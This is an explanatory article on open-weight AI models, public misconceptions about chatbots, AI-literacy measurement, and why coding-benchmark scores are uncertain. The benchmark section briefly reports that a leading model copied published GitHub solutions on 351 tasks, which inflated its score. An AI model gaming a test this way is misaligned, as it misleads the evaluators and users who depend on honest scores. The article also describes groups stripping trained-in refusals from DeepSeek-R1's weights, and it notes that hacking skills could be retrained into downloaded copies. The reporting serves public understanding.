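# Open-weight models and how non-experts can assess claims about AI

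## What an AI model is and what is released with it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a program that turns input text into output text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model, which is then called a closed model. If the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and run them, it is an open-weight model. Most of what the public hears about a model's abilities or dangers comes from the company that made it, but outsiders can test some of those claims when the weights are published.

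A statement of this kind appeared on 23 October 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* has the sentence that, across benchmarks of coding, knowledge and work in many steps, the model "matches or approaches the strongest proprietary models". News readers met a shorter version the same day from Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*: the company says its model rivals top US models on coding. To judge either sentence, a reader would have to know:

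- which benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) the company chose, and how the model does on others
- who ran the tests, and with what tools, settings and spending limits
- whether the test questions were in the data that trained the model
- which closed models counted as "the strongest", and whether the testers scored bare models or finished products
- how much the scores would move if someone ran the tests again
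- whether the files that the public can download are the model that took the tests.

The choice of benchmark alone can change which model ranks higher. Amazon (2026) published scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro when it launched its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. On DeepSWE, a set of software-engineering tasks, Kimi scored 77.9, ahead of two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (71.3) and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (71.2). On Terminal-Bench Science, Kimi scored 35.7, behind Claude Opus 5.5 (61.2) and GPT-6 Astra (67.9). Moonshot AI announced Kimi without downloadable files, which it promised by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. Until then, outsiders could try the model only on the company's servers.

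### Tokens, weights and training

A language model handles text in tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. A fixed table called the tokenizer converts text into tokens and back. Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which K3.1 Pro descends, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card (Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*). A model card is the data sheet that developers publish with a model.

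The model takes a sequence of tokens and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The computation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies by. Engineers also call them parameters, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. In pretraining, the developer starts with random weights and has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch, a procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next tokens more probable. The resulting weights are not a database of documents, although a model can reproduce passages that recurred often in its training text.

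After pretraining alone, a model continues whatever text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Fine-tuning, also called post-training, further adjusts the same weights using a smaller, more targeted set of material, such as sample conversations and answers that people have rated. A growing share of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI reported that the score on its in-house test of long coding tasks rose from 55.95% to 61.2%. After training ends, the weights stay fixed, even during conversations with users.

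### How a reply comes out

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model assigns 60% to "mat", 30% to "sofa" and 10% to "roof". (A real model spreads some probability over its whole vocabulary.) Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that ends the reply. Models that "think" before answering generate their reasoning in the same way.

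Whoever runs the model can adjust the draw. The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *z*ᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. At *T* = 1 the example stands as given. At *T* = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so that "mat" rises to about 78%, "sofa" falls to 20% and "roof" to 2%. As *T* approaches zero, "mat" wins every time. A second setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens: the software keeps the smallest group of top candidates whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, so a top-p of 0.9 would remove "roof". Moonshot AI tested Kimi K3 at temperature 1.0, with a top-p of 0.95 for single questions. At such settings a model can answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, with nothing about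 it having changed.

### The model and the deployed system

People usually use a model as part of a deployed system, which combines the model with hidden instructions, filters, search, memory and other tools. The same weights can perform quite differently in two such systems. On Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, Kimi K3 scored 43.5 without tools and 56.0 with them. Two people could therefore form different opinions of Kimi K3 if only one of them used an app with those tools. The system does not always matter this much. On DeepSWE, Kimi K3 scored 67.5 in Moonshot AI's own coding software and 67.3 in a rival program.

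A tester who sees only the final text from a closed model cannot tell whether a success or failure came from the model, an instruction the company placed ahead of the user's question, or a filter that altered the reply afterwards. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem.

The problem affects published comparisons too. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has fallbacks, which route some requests away from the main model. When Moonshot AI ran it on an in-house benchmark of 80 coding tasks, including some on cybersecurity, 13 tasks triggered a fallback and it refused one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly cautions that the scores for Fable 5 and OpenAI's Sol in its price and performance chart are those of deployed systems with fallbacks. A table that sets Kimi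 K3 beside Fable 5 therefore compares a model with a product, which is fair for readers deciding which to buy but a poor guide to which company trained the stronger model.

### Four levels of access

The most limited access an outsider can have is a chat app, where the user types text and gets text back. The company chooses the hidden instructions, the sampling settings and the version of the model, and it may change any of them without notice. A user can show that the system is able to do something by getting it to do it once, and can collect examples of failure, but both give little evidence of how the system will behave next month.

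A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send text to the company's servers, usually for a fee per token. This makes systematic testing practical, because an outsider can send thousands of questions, write instructions to suit the test and sometimes set the temperature. But the company still runs the model and can change or withdraw it. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether models could recognise prime numbers, in which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with the June ones. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

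Downloadable weights remove that difficulty. The outsider receives the weights, the tokenizer, a description of the model's structure and enough code to run it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, has the files, a few lines of code for loading them, and a licence. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run exactly the same version years later, remove every filter and hidden instruction, fine-tune the model further, and examine its internal computations. They can also read the full probability distribution, which in medical diagnosis, for example, would show how much probability the model gave to the second most likely disease. Asking a chatbot how sure it is doesn't provide the same information, because the figure it writes may not match its internal probabilities.

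The holder of the weights does not get an account of how they were produced. NVIDIA (2026), which hosts Kimi K3 for customers, lists the size, collection and labelling of the model's training data as "Undisclosed".

A fully open release also includes the training data, the training code and intermediate versions of the model saved during training. Outsiders can then search the data for benchmark questions, or track how an ability develops across the saved versions. Anyone with enough money can also change one part of the data or code and train the model again.

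### Open weights and open source

Companies and journalists often call any model with downloadable weights "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", which is enough detail about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must fully describe the data, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and must list which parts are public or for sale and where to get them.

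The definition does not require developers to publish the data itself. Some data, such as medical records, cannot lawfully be published, and the Open Source Initiative argued that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Others want a stricter standard. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the computer scientist James Landay calls a release of weights alone "open distribution" and asks for either the data or a description of it thorough enough to audit.

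Almost no prominent developers meet even the milder standard. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the required information about training data. That requirement comes from the AI definition, but the ten-point list Mozilla prints beside the finding is the older definition for software, which has no such requirement.

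A licence sets out what people may do with the files they receive, and a permissive one can cover a release that includes no information about data. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's first report had a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative, but the organisation warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that this does not mean they meet its AI definition. Other developers write their own licences. Lambert (2026) says in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to the model to have a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue. When Amazon describes Ergo as "a fully open-weights model", "fully" refers to the weights, so readers cannot infer from it whether the data was released.

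### How much memory a model needs

Whether a download is of any use to a private person depends mostly on memory, because a computer has to hold all the weights at once to run the model at a reasonable speed. The amount is easy to work out. Computers store each weight in a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte, so:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly train models with 16 bits per weight, enough to distinguish 65,536 values. Quantisation rounds the weights so that they can be stored with fewer bits. A 4-bit version rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels. Each small group of neighbouring weights shares a scaling factor that adjusts the levels to fit the range of weights in that group.

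Qwen3.8-27B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2026, has 27 billion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, it needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI publishes its weights already in 4-bit form, so it needs 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 TB.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives. The table compares the formula's results with listed file sizes. The sizes for two versions of the Alibaba model come from *Qwen3.8 27B GPTQ Int4* and MKRWW's *Qwen3.8-27B-int4-AutoRound*, and those for Amazon's model come from TrustList's *Ergo launch*.

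| Model | Parameters | Bits per weight | Formula | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 16 | 54 GB | 55.6 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 4 | 13.5 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 16 | 2.2 TB | 2.22 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 8 | 1.1 TB | 1.17 TB |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 4 | 550 GB | 626 GB |

The small excess for Qwen at 16 bits arises because the model's name rounds its parameter count, which is 27.78 billion. At 4 bits, the scaling factors take up space, and whoever makes the file usually leaves some sensitive parts at higher precision. The text of the conversation also needs memory.

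An individual can run Qwen3.8-27B on a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory. IntuitionLabs put the price of a used one at roughly $1,343 in September 2026. It also cites tests by the technical blog Quesma in which accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, stayed close to the full-precision score when the weights were rounded to 4 bits but fell towards random guessing at 1 bit.

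Kimi K3 is too large for such a card. Its published files come to more than 1.5 TB, enough to fill about 65 of them, and NVIDIA lists eight of its GB300 data-centre units as the test hardware. The model uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, because its design divides most of them into 896 "experts" and uses 16 at a time. This reduces computation but not memory, since the next token may need different experts. Most people who want to use Kimi K3 must therefore go through a company that hosts it, which gives them only the access a programming interface provides, and they have to trust the host about what is running.

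Downloads reflect these limits. Among models of known size, those under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to Hugging Face figures reported by the Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*.

### Who publishes open weights

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, the strongest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) placed about three months behind the best closed model. Alibaba publishes the Qwen series, which runs from small models to the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, makes GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek makes the models that carry its name. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights,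 and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight.

Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, made two days after Ergo's release. Other American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Spark Open, Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling models, Google's Gemma series and NVIDIA's Nemotron series. NVIDIA releases more than most developers do, including much but not all of its training data. Europe's main open-weight model is Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model from the French company Mistral. In *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, Stanciuc (2026) reported the release of its weights in October.

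Fully open models mostly come from elsewhere. Lambert, who helped build one of them, lists Olmo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, SmolLM from Hugging Face and the community project Marin. A public consortium in Switzerland has also trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

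## What non-experts believe about AI, and which knowledge helps them judge it

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. Mishra (2026) analysed their public data in *How do people think AI works?* The most common answer, at 45%, was that the system looks up the exact answer in a database. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each reply. Only 28% correctly answered that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, with 27% answering correctly and 44% choosing the database.

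People knew more about what chatbots do, with 86% correctly saying that they write and answer questions in text. When asked how AI learns to write, 39% chose the best answer, that it read huge amounts of text, while 33% thought that programmers wrote down rules and 23% that people typed in answers to millions of questions. Mishra also reports that only 51% know that AI can make things up, but that question was about the word "hallucination", so some people who got it wrong may know that chatbots make errors without knowing the term.

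People may also have had a good reason to choose the database answer. Many chatbots can now search the web, and none of the four options mentioned searching, so someone who had seen a chatbot do it may have picked the database as the closest option. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about language models, includes a card explaining that even when a deployed system searches the web, the model still writes the reply, which may not match what the search found.

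### What each false picture leads people to expect

A chatbot's model produces real and invented citations by the same process, so detail is no evidence that an answer is true. Someone who pictures a database will instead assume that a court case cited with a date and a judge must be on file somewhere. *PatchLens* (2026), a project on explaining the insides of models to non-experts, has a quiz question about a chatbot without search that cites a court case that does not exist. Another question is about a chatbot without search that gives a correct answer, and one of the wrong options is that the model looked the answer up in an internal database. A person who supposes that chatbots make up their wrong answers and look up their correct ones could easily get the first question right and the second wrong.

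People who think a model's replies were written in advance make different mistakes. If staff had written every reply, the company would have approved any offensive or false ones, and the system couldn't handle a question nobody had foreseen. People who believe this are therefore likely to underestimate what a model can do and overestimate how much its maker controls. Those who believe programmers wrote the model's rules are also likely to overestimate that control, because they would expect the company to be able to find a faulty rule and correct it. But developers mostly have to change a model's behaviour by training it further, and they can't be sure what else will change.

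Some people may not think of a chatbot when they hear "AI". In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Chatbots were named by 29%, and robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*, by 8% (*What do Americans think AI is?*, 2026). People who read a headline about the dangers of "AI" are therefore thinking of different things.

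It would be natural to conclude that these false pictures make people trust chatbots too much, and Mishra suggests as much. The evidence for that step is thin. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 about their trust in information from chatbots. The share who trusted it at least somewhat was:

- 71% on public services
- 70% on climate change
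- 69% on legal matters
- 67% on health
- 63% on elections
- 38% on personal relationships.

Respondents trusted chatbots more than newspapers, television and social media, but less than experts and online search. Regular users' odds of reporting trust were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents. These figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample came from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take surveys. In this sample, 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

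Enock and Margetts did not ask people how they think chatbots work, so their survey can't link trust to any particular belief about that. If the American figures are a guide, regular users are about as likely as everyone else to picture a chatbot as a database, so that belief does not explain why they are more trusting. It may also be reasonable to trust a system "somewhat" when it is usually right about public services.

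### Six misconceptions and the questions that correct them

The surveys cover only the crudest mistakes. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) describes errors that also turn up among journalists, researchers and publishers. Lin argues that each error contains some truth about current systems but confuses two things that need to be kept apart.

| Misconception | True part | What it mixes up | Question that corrects it |
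|---|---|---|---|
| A model is just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches it to predict the next token | The training task and the abilities of the finished system | How does its behaviour change when it has tools? |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pretraining fits the patterns in a vast body of text | Everything the model could write and the sample someone saw | What happens with other prompts and sampling settings? |
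| It only repeats memorised text | Models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Compressed traces in the weights and a store of documents | Is this output really a copy, or nearly one? |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but a product may keep records | The weights, the current conversation and separate storage | Where does this product keep information, and how does it reuse it? |
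| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have removable filters | Changes to the weights and filters around the model | What changes with and without the fine-tuning, if the filters stay the same? |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Doing a task well and being an agent with beliefs and wishes | Which tasks can it do reliably, and what agency is someone attributing to it? |

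Lin's best evidence on autocomplete comes from FreshQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4's accuracy on it rose by 32.6% to 49% when software placed search results in the prompt, while the model itself stayed the same. Lin also cites GeneGPT, a model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. This evidence is weaker because the scores come from several models, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

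The "average of the internet" slogan is closer to the truth than Lin's label suggests. Lin blames bland output mainly on product choices, such as a low temperature and training that rewards generic phrasing, and notes that a model can produce unusual results when something else checks its attempts. AlphaEvolve, which pairs a language model with an automatic scorer, worked on 67 mathematical problems, matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. But Lin also cites a study in which judges rated stories written with a model's help as more creative individually, though the stories resembled each other more. The slogan fairly describes what many users get, but not the limits of what models can do.

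The remedy for memorised text is to look for the source. Lin complains that publishers warn mainly about copied passages and neglect a problem Lin considers more common, in which a model restates a source's argument or method in new words without giving credit. Searching for a matching sentence would not catch that.

One real warning that bears on the misconception about memory comes from the American Psychological Association, which tells authors that "the organization which runs the generative AI will likely have access" to whatever they enter. Lin objects that this treats every product alike, although products differ in what they record, how long they keep it, and whether they train on it later. Lin's question, where the information is kept, improves on the warning. An author who pastes a confidential manuscript into a chat app sends it to a company's servers, and needs to read that company's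 terms. An author who runs a downloaded open-weight model on a private computer sends it nowhere, provided that no other software on the machine passes it on. The warning is still literally true in the second case, because the author is then the one running the AI. The question also removes a different worry, which appears as a wrong option in the *PatchLens* quiz, that examples in a prompt permanently update the weights for all future users. The weights stay fixed during conversations, so a secret typed into a chatbot can get into a later model only if the company saves the conversation and trains on it.

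The misconception about safety training matters most for open-weight models. Lin's example is DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that avoids some political subjects, such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. In DeepSeek's own app, filters on the company's servers monitor the conversation and interrupt or overwrite replies. Fine-tuning also put refusals and official answers into the weights, so someone who downloads them avoids the filters but doesn't get the uncensored model they might expect. Outside groups then removed much of this censorship, some by fine-tuning the model on factual answers to the suppressed questions, others by finding and editing the weights most involved. They reported that the model's other abilities largely survived.

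Moonshot AI says it has reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Whether this affects downloaded copies depends on how the company did it. A filter on the company's servers would not be included in the download, while a reduction made through training would be, although the owner of a copy may be able to train the skill back in. A reader who knows only that a model "has safeguards" can't tell which method the company used.

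The last misconception also appears in publishers' rules. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Chenghua Lin, 2026) reports a survey of 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners on whether AI can be creative. Of the public, 74% strongly believed that it cannot, compared with 32% of the practitioners. The respondents came largely from mailing lists and social media, so the percentages don't describe any wider population. Loakman and Chenghua Lin suggest that the groups may partly mean different things by creativity, since it can require intention or only the production of new ideas. No benchmark will settle that disagreement, but somebody can test how reliably the system performs a named task, which is Zhicheng Lin's question.

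Lin's paper contains no data. Lin argues for the six questions but does not test whether people who learn them judge claims about AI any better.

### Feeling informed and being informed

Researchers who study whether knowledge helps usually use the term AI literacy for the knowledge and skills that let a person without specialist training use and judge AI systems. They measure it with self-report questionnaires, which ask people to rate statements about themselves such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", or with objective tests, whose questions have right and wrong answers. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reports that 13 of the 16 scales a review had found by mid-2024 were self-report questionnaires. The cheaper questionnaires would be good enough if the two methods gave similar results.

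The two kinds of measure seem almost unrelated. Verí combined three studies that had given both to the same people and found a correlation of *r* = .055. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Squaring *r* shows that one score accounts for 0.3% of the variation in the other.

The three correlations were .21 among 120 people, .04 among 514 and .05 among 2,131. To combine them, Verí converted each one with the formula

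*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*))

and took a weighted average, which the same formula in reverse turns back into a correlation. The weights depend on the size of each study and on how much the true correlation seems to vary between studies. Verí's estimate of that variation was close to zero, so the weight of a study with *N* participants is roughly *N* − 3. This gives the largest study 77% of the total.

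That study reports a p-value of .11, meaning that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero 11% of the time, but a correlation of .05 among 2,131 people should give a p-value of about .02. Perhaps fewer people answered both measures, or one of the figures is wrong. Without this study, the combined correlation is .107, with a 95% interval from −.747 to .828, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. With it, the interval runs from −.047 to .156. All three studies come from one research programme, used versions of the same questionnaire and tested German speakers.

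So the exact figure is very uncertain and could be zero, but there are two reasons to believe the relation is weak. First, in two of the three studies, the objective test correlated at .58 or .59 with another objective test of AI knowledge, so it was measuring something, and people's self-ratings did not track it. Second, a separate team got a similar result in another country. In *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave a self-rating questionnaire and an objective test to 288 practising and trainee teachers in Taiwan. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from .07 to .24. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did poorly on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored near the average.

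Zhang and colleagues contradict themselves on whether courses about AI make people overconfident. In their results section, they report overestimation only among teachers who had studied AI literacy before, but in their discussion they describe it as milder among those teachers than among the rest.

### Whether tested knowledge predicts anything useful

A high score on a knowledge test is of little use to a person unless it goes with better performance at something. Jin and colleagues developed the Generative AI Literacy Test (GLAT), which has 20 multiple-choice questions, with 355 students in higher education. In the study that Verí describes, 83 people took the GLAT, rated their own skill with ChatGPT and then did tasks with the help of generative AI. Jin and colleagues used both scores to predict the task results, accounting for each person's initial performance and ability to read charts.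 The GLAT predicted performance better than self-rating, which had a slightly negative coefficient that was not distinguishable from zero.

This is the clearest evidence that people who know more facts about generative AI tend to use it better, though it comes from one small sample. Zhang and colleagues criticise the GLAT for asking about technical topics such as tokenization, which most teachers have never studied, so someone may score low only because they don't know the vocabulary.

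In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025) raised the same worry about another test. They worked with a US Navy robotics course for people who would operate AI systems without building them. They began with an established test of general AI knowledge, which includes a question about which of several research fields is part of AI. After a first group of 13 trainees took it, they removed 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones. A second group of 13 took the revised test before and after the course. Their scores on the course's own quizzes rose clearly, but their scores on the general test did not. They did worse afterwards on questions about handling data, which Bogart and colleagues connect to the course having taught the skill without stressing the terms.

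The second group then competed against five military intelligence specialists. The competition included a scenario-based multiple-choice test. In one scenario, a model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and its users check the predictions against maintenance reports that contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The competitor has to recognize that inconsistent labels will make it hard for the model to learn anything useful. Bogart and colleagues compared both tests with three practical tasks, using the ten people who had completed everything.

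| Practical task | Correlation with general test | Correlation with scenario test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices in open-ended answers | .24 | .70 |
| Collecting and describing images to train a model | .51 | .39 |
| Choosing and labelling images for a robot's recognition model | .43 | .61 |

Bogart and colleagues conclude that the scenario test was the better measure and that the general test did not broadly predict performance, but a sample of ten people is too small to support that. With ten people, a correlation has to exceed about .63 to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, and only one of the six does. The general test's correlation of .43 is compatible with anything from a weak negative relation to a very strong positive one. The general test also did better than the scenario test on one task, collecting the images. They write that it did better on the open-ended answers,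 but their published correlations show the opposite. Scores on the two tests correlated at .74, so people who did well on one generally did well on the other.

The study is more convincing about what was wrong with the old questions. One relied on the claim that humans are better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another on the claim that people can spot an AI because it doesn't understand irony. Both claims were reasonable to teach a few years earlier, but Bogart and colleagues dropped the questions as outdated. Someone who had learned these claims would now be worse informed than someone who had never heard them.

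None of these tasks involved deciding whether a statement is true. Lau and colleagues came closer in work that Verí also reviews. Their questionnaire has 13 items about how far people verify what an AI tells them, want to understand it, and reflect on their use of it. Across six studies with a total of 1,341 participants, people with higher scores tended to check more often and in more varied ways, and to judge claims more accurately in a fact-checking task that used a GPT model. This self-report measure did predict performance. Perhaps people can report their habits more accurately than their competence, but these results do not establish that explanation.

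### Why knowing less can go with liking AI more

In data from several countries and six further studies, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, *Journal of Marketing*, 2025) found that people with lower AI literacy were generally more open to using AI. They did not think AI was more capable or more ethical than people with higher literacy did. Tully and colleagues explain that this is because AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and they feel awe when it does something that appears to need human qualities. The effect was weaker for tasks that do not seem to need such qualities, which fits this explanation.

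A study in Israel found a similar pattern for trust. Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested 800 adult internet users and, as Verí reports, those who knew more about how to evaluate AI's knowledge claims, and about AI's place in society, trusted generative AI less. In the British survey, however, regular users were 19 points more positive about chatbots than other people on a 100-point scale, and having a degree made no detectable difference. Enock and Margetts did not measure AI literacy, so their findings are compatible with the Israeli ones. People can use a chatbot every day without knowing how it works, as the regular users who believed in the database also suggest.

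Somebody who distrusts every claim about AI will be wrong about the true ones, so being less receptive does not necessarily make a person a better judge. To show that knowledge improves judgement, a study has to measure whether people get the answer right, as Lau and colleagues did, not only whether they become more wary.

### Which knowledge is worth having

Verí sorts the available measures into four areas: knowledge and use, checking of AI output, reliance on AI, and control of AI systems that act for their users. None covers judging a developer's published claim that a model is capable or safe. The evidence on which knowledge helps non-experts judge such claims is therefore indirect, and it supports a fairly short list.

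- Do not take feeling well informed as a sign of being well informed. This is tested: the correlations are weak in Germany's language area and in Taiwan.
- Know the basic facts of how generative AI produces text, including that true and false answers come from the same process. Such knowledge predicted better work with AI among Jin and colleagues' 83 participants. That it helps people judge claims about AI is only argued.
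- Check an important answer against a source other than the chatbot. This is tested as an association between people's habits and their accuracy, which leaves open how much teaching the habit would help.
- Practise on concrete cases, such as asking whether the data behind a model was good enough for the job. This is barely tested, since the support comes from ten people.
- Ask whether a claim is about a model or a deployed system, and whether a behaviour comes from the weights or from something around them. Lin argues for this, and nobody has yet tested whether it improves readers' judgement.
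- Do not memorise lists of things that AI cannot do. This is argued from the test questions on theorems and irony, which went out of date within a few years.

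## How a benchmark score is produced and how uncertain it is

Companies usually support claims about a model's ability with benchmark scores. Kimi K3, for example, scored 97.5% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which tests whether a model can repair and extend real software. To produce that score, somebody had to choose the tasks, write the instructions, give the model tools and a time limit, and decide what counts as a solution. Each choice can change the score, sometimes by more than the gap between competing models.

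The benchmark's tasks come from changes that programmers made to 11 open-source projects. One task is from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes. The model receives the project's code from before the change and an instruction to add a feature that finds the applications installed on a Mac. After the model edits the code, software runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while the rest already passed and check that the model has not broken anything. The model solves the task only if every test listed for the task passes, and its score is the percentage of tasks it solves.

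### Choosing and wording the tasks

One hidden test in the Vuls task supplies an application that has no readable name of its own, in a folder called Sample.app. The test expects the new code to report "Sample", but the original instruction did not mention removing ".app", and no system passed. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) added the missing requirement to the instruction and left the test unchanged. All five systems it compared then solved the task.

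Faults like this were common. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the original benchmark's tasks were broken, and the company stopped recommending the benchmark. An instruction that omits a requirement lowers scores by making correct solutions fail, while a test that checks too little raises them by letting incomplete solutions pass. The best score on the original 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but because of these faults, nobody could tell from the score alone how many tasks the best model had really solved. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. Whenever their engineers corrected an instruction, a second engineer had to solve the task using only the new text.

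Figures about broken tasks also need careful reading. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audited 138 problems from an older benchmark and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. OpenAI had picked those problems because one of its models often failed them. The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500.

Even when every task is sound, a company could truthfully report a small lead or a large one, depending on which tasks it counts. On the full V2 set, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 94.9%, a lead of 2 points. On a "Hard" subset of 51 tasks, which Dan and colleagues selected partly because models had failed them, the scores were 90.2% and 58.8%, a lead of about 31 points.

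### Tools, attempts and limits

Testers let a model work on software through a scaffold (or harness), a program that runs the model's commands on a computer, returns the results and repeats this until the work is finished. The scaffold mini-swe-agent offers only a command line and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in each of these scaffolds and measured the percentage of the 642 tasks each model solved.

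| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

Changing the scaffold hardly affected the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but it changed Inkling's by 7.5 points. Other studies have found bigger effects. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Anthropic's own, Claude Code. A company's own scaffold does not always raise its model's score. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 75.5% with mini-swe-agent, but 73.6% and 69.8% respectively with their makers' scaffolds. That test had only 53 tasks, so the differences amount to one task and three tasks.

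A reader who sees only a bare entry such as "Model M, 65%" can't tell whether the model behaves like GLM-5.3 or like Inkling. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, calls such an entry uninformative, which is too strong because many scaffold effects are small.

Internet access is another part of the test setup. Before Dan and colleagues blocked the code-sharing site GitHub, one leading model copied published solutions from it on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are equivalent to 16 points on the original benchmark.

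Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several systems ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One used DeepSWE-preview, an open-weight coding model (unconnected with the benchmark called DeepSWE). It solved 34.4% of tasks on an average single attempt. If one success in five attempts was enough, it solved 52.9%, and if all five had to succeed, 15.5%. They calculated these figures from the ten runs. For a task that a system solved in *c* of *m* runs, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen runs is a success is

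1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

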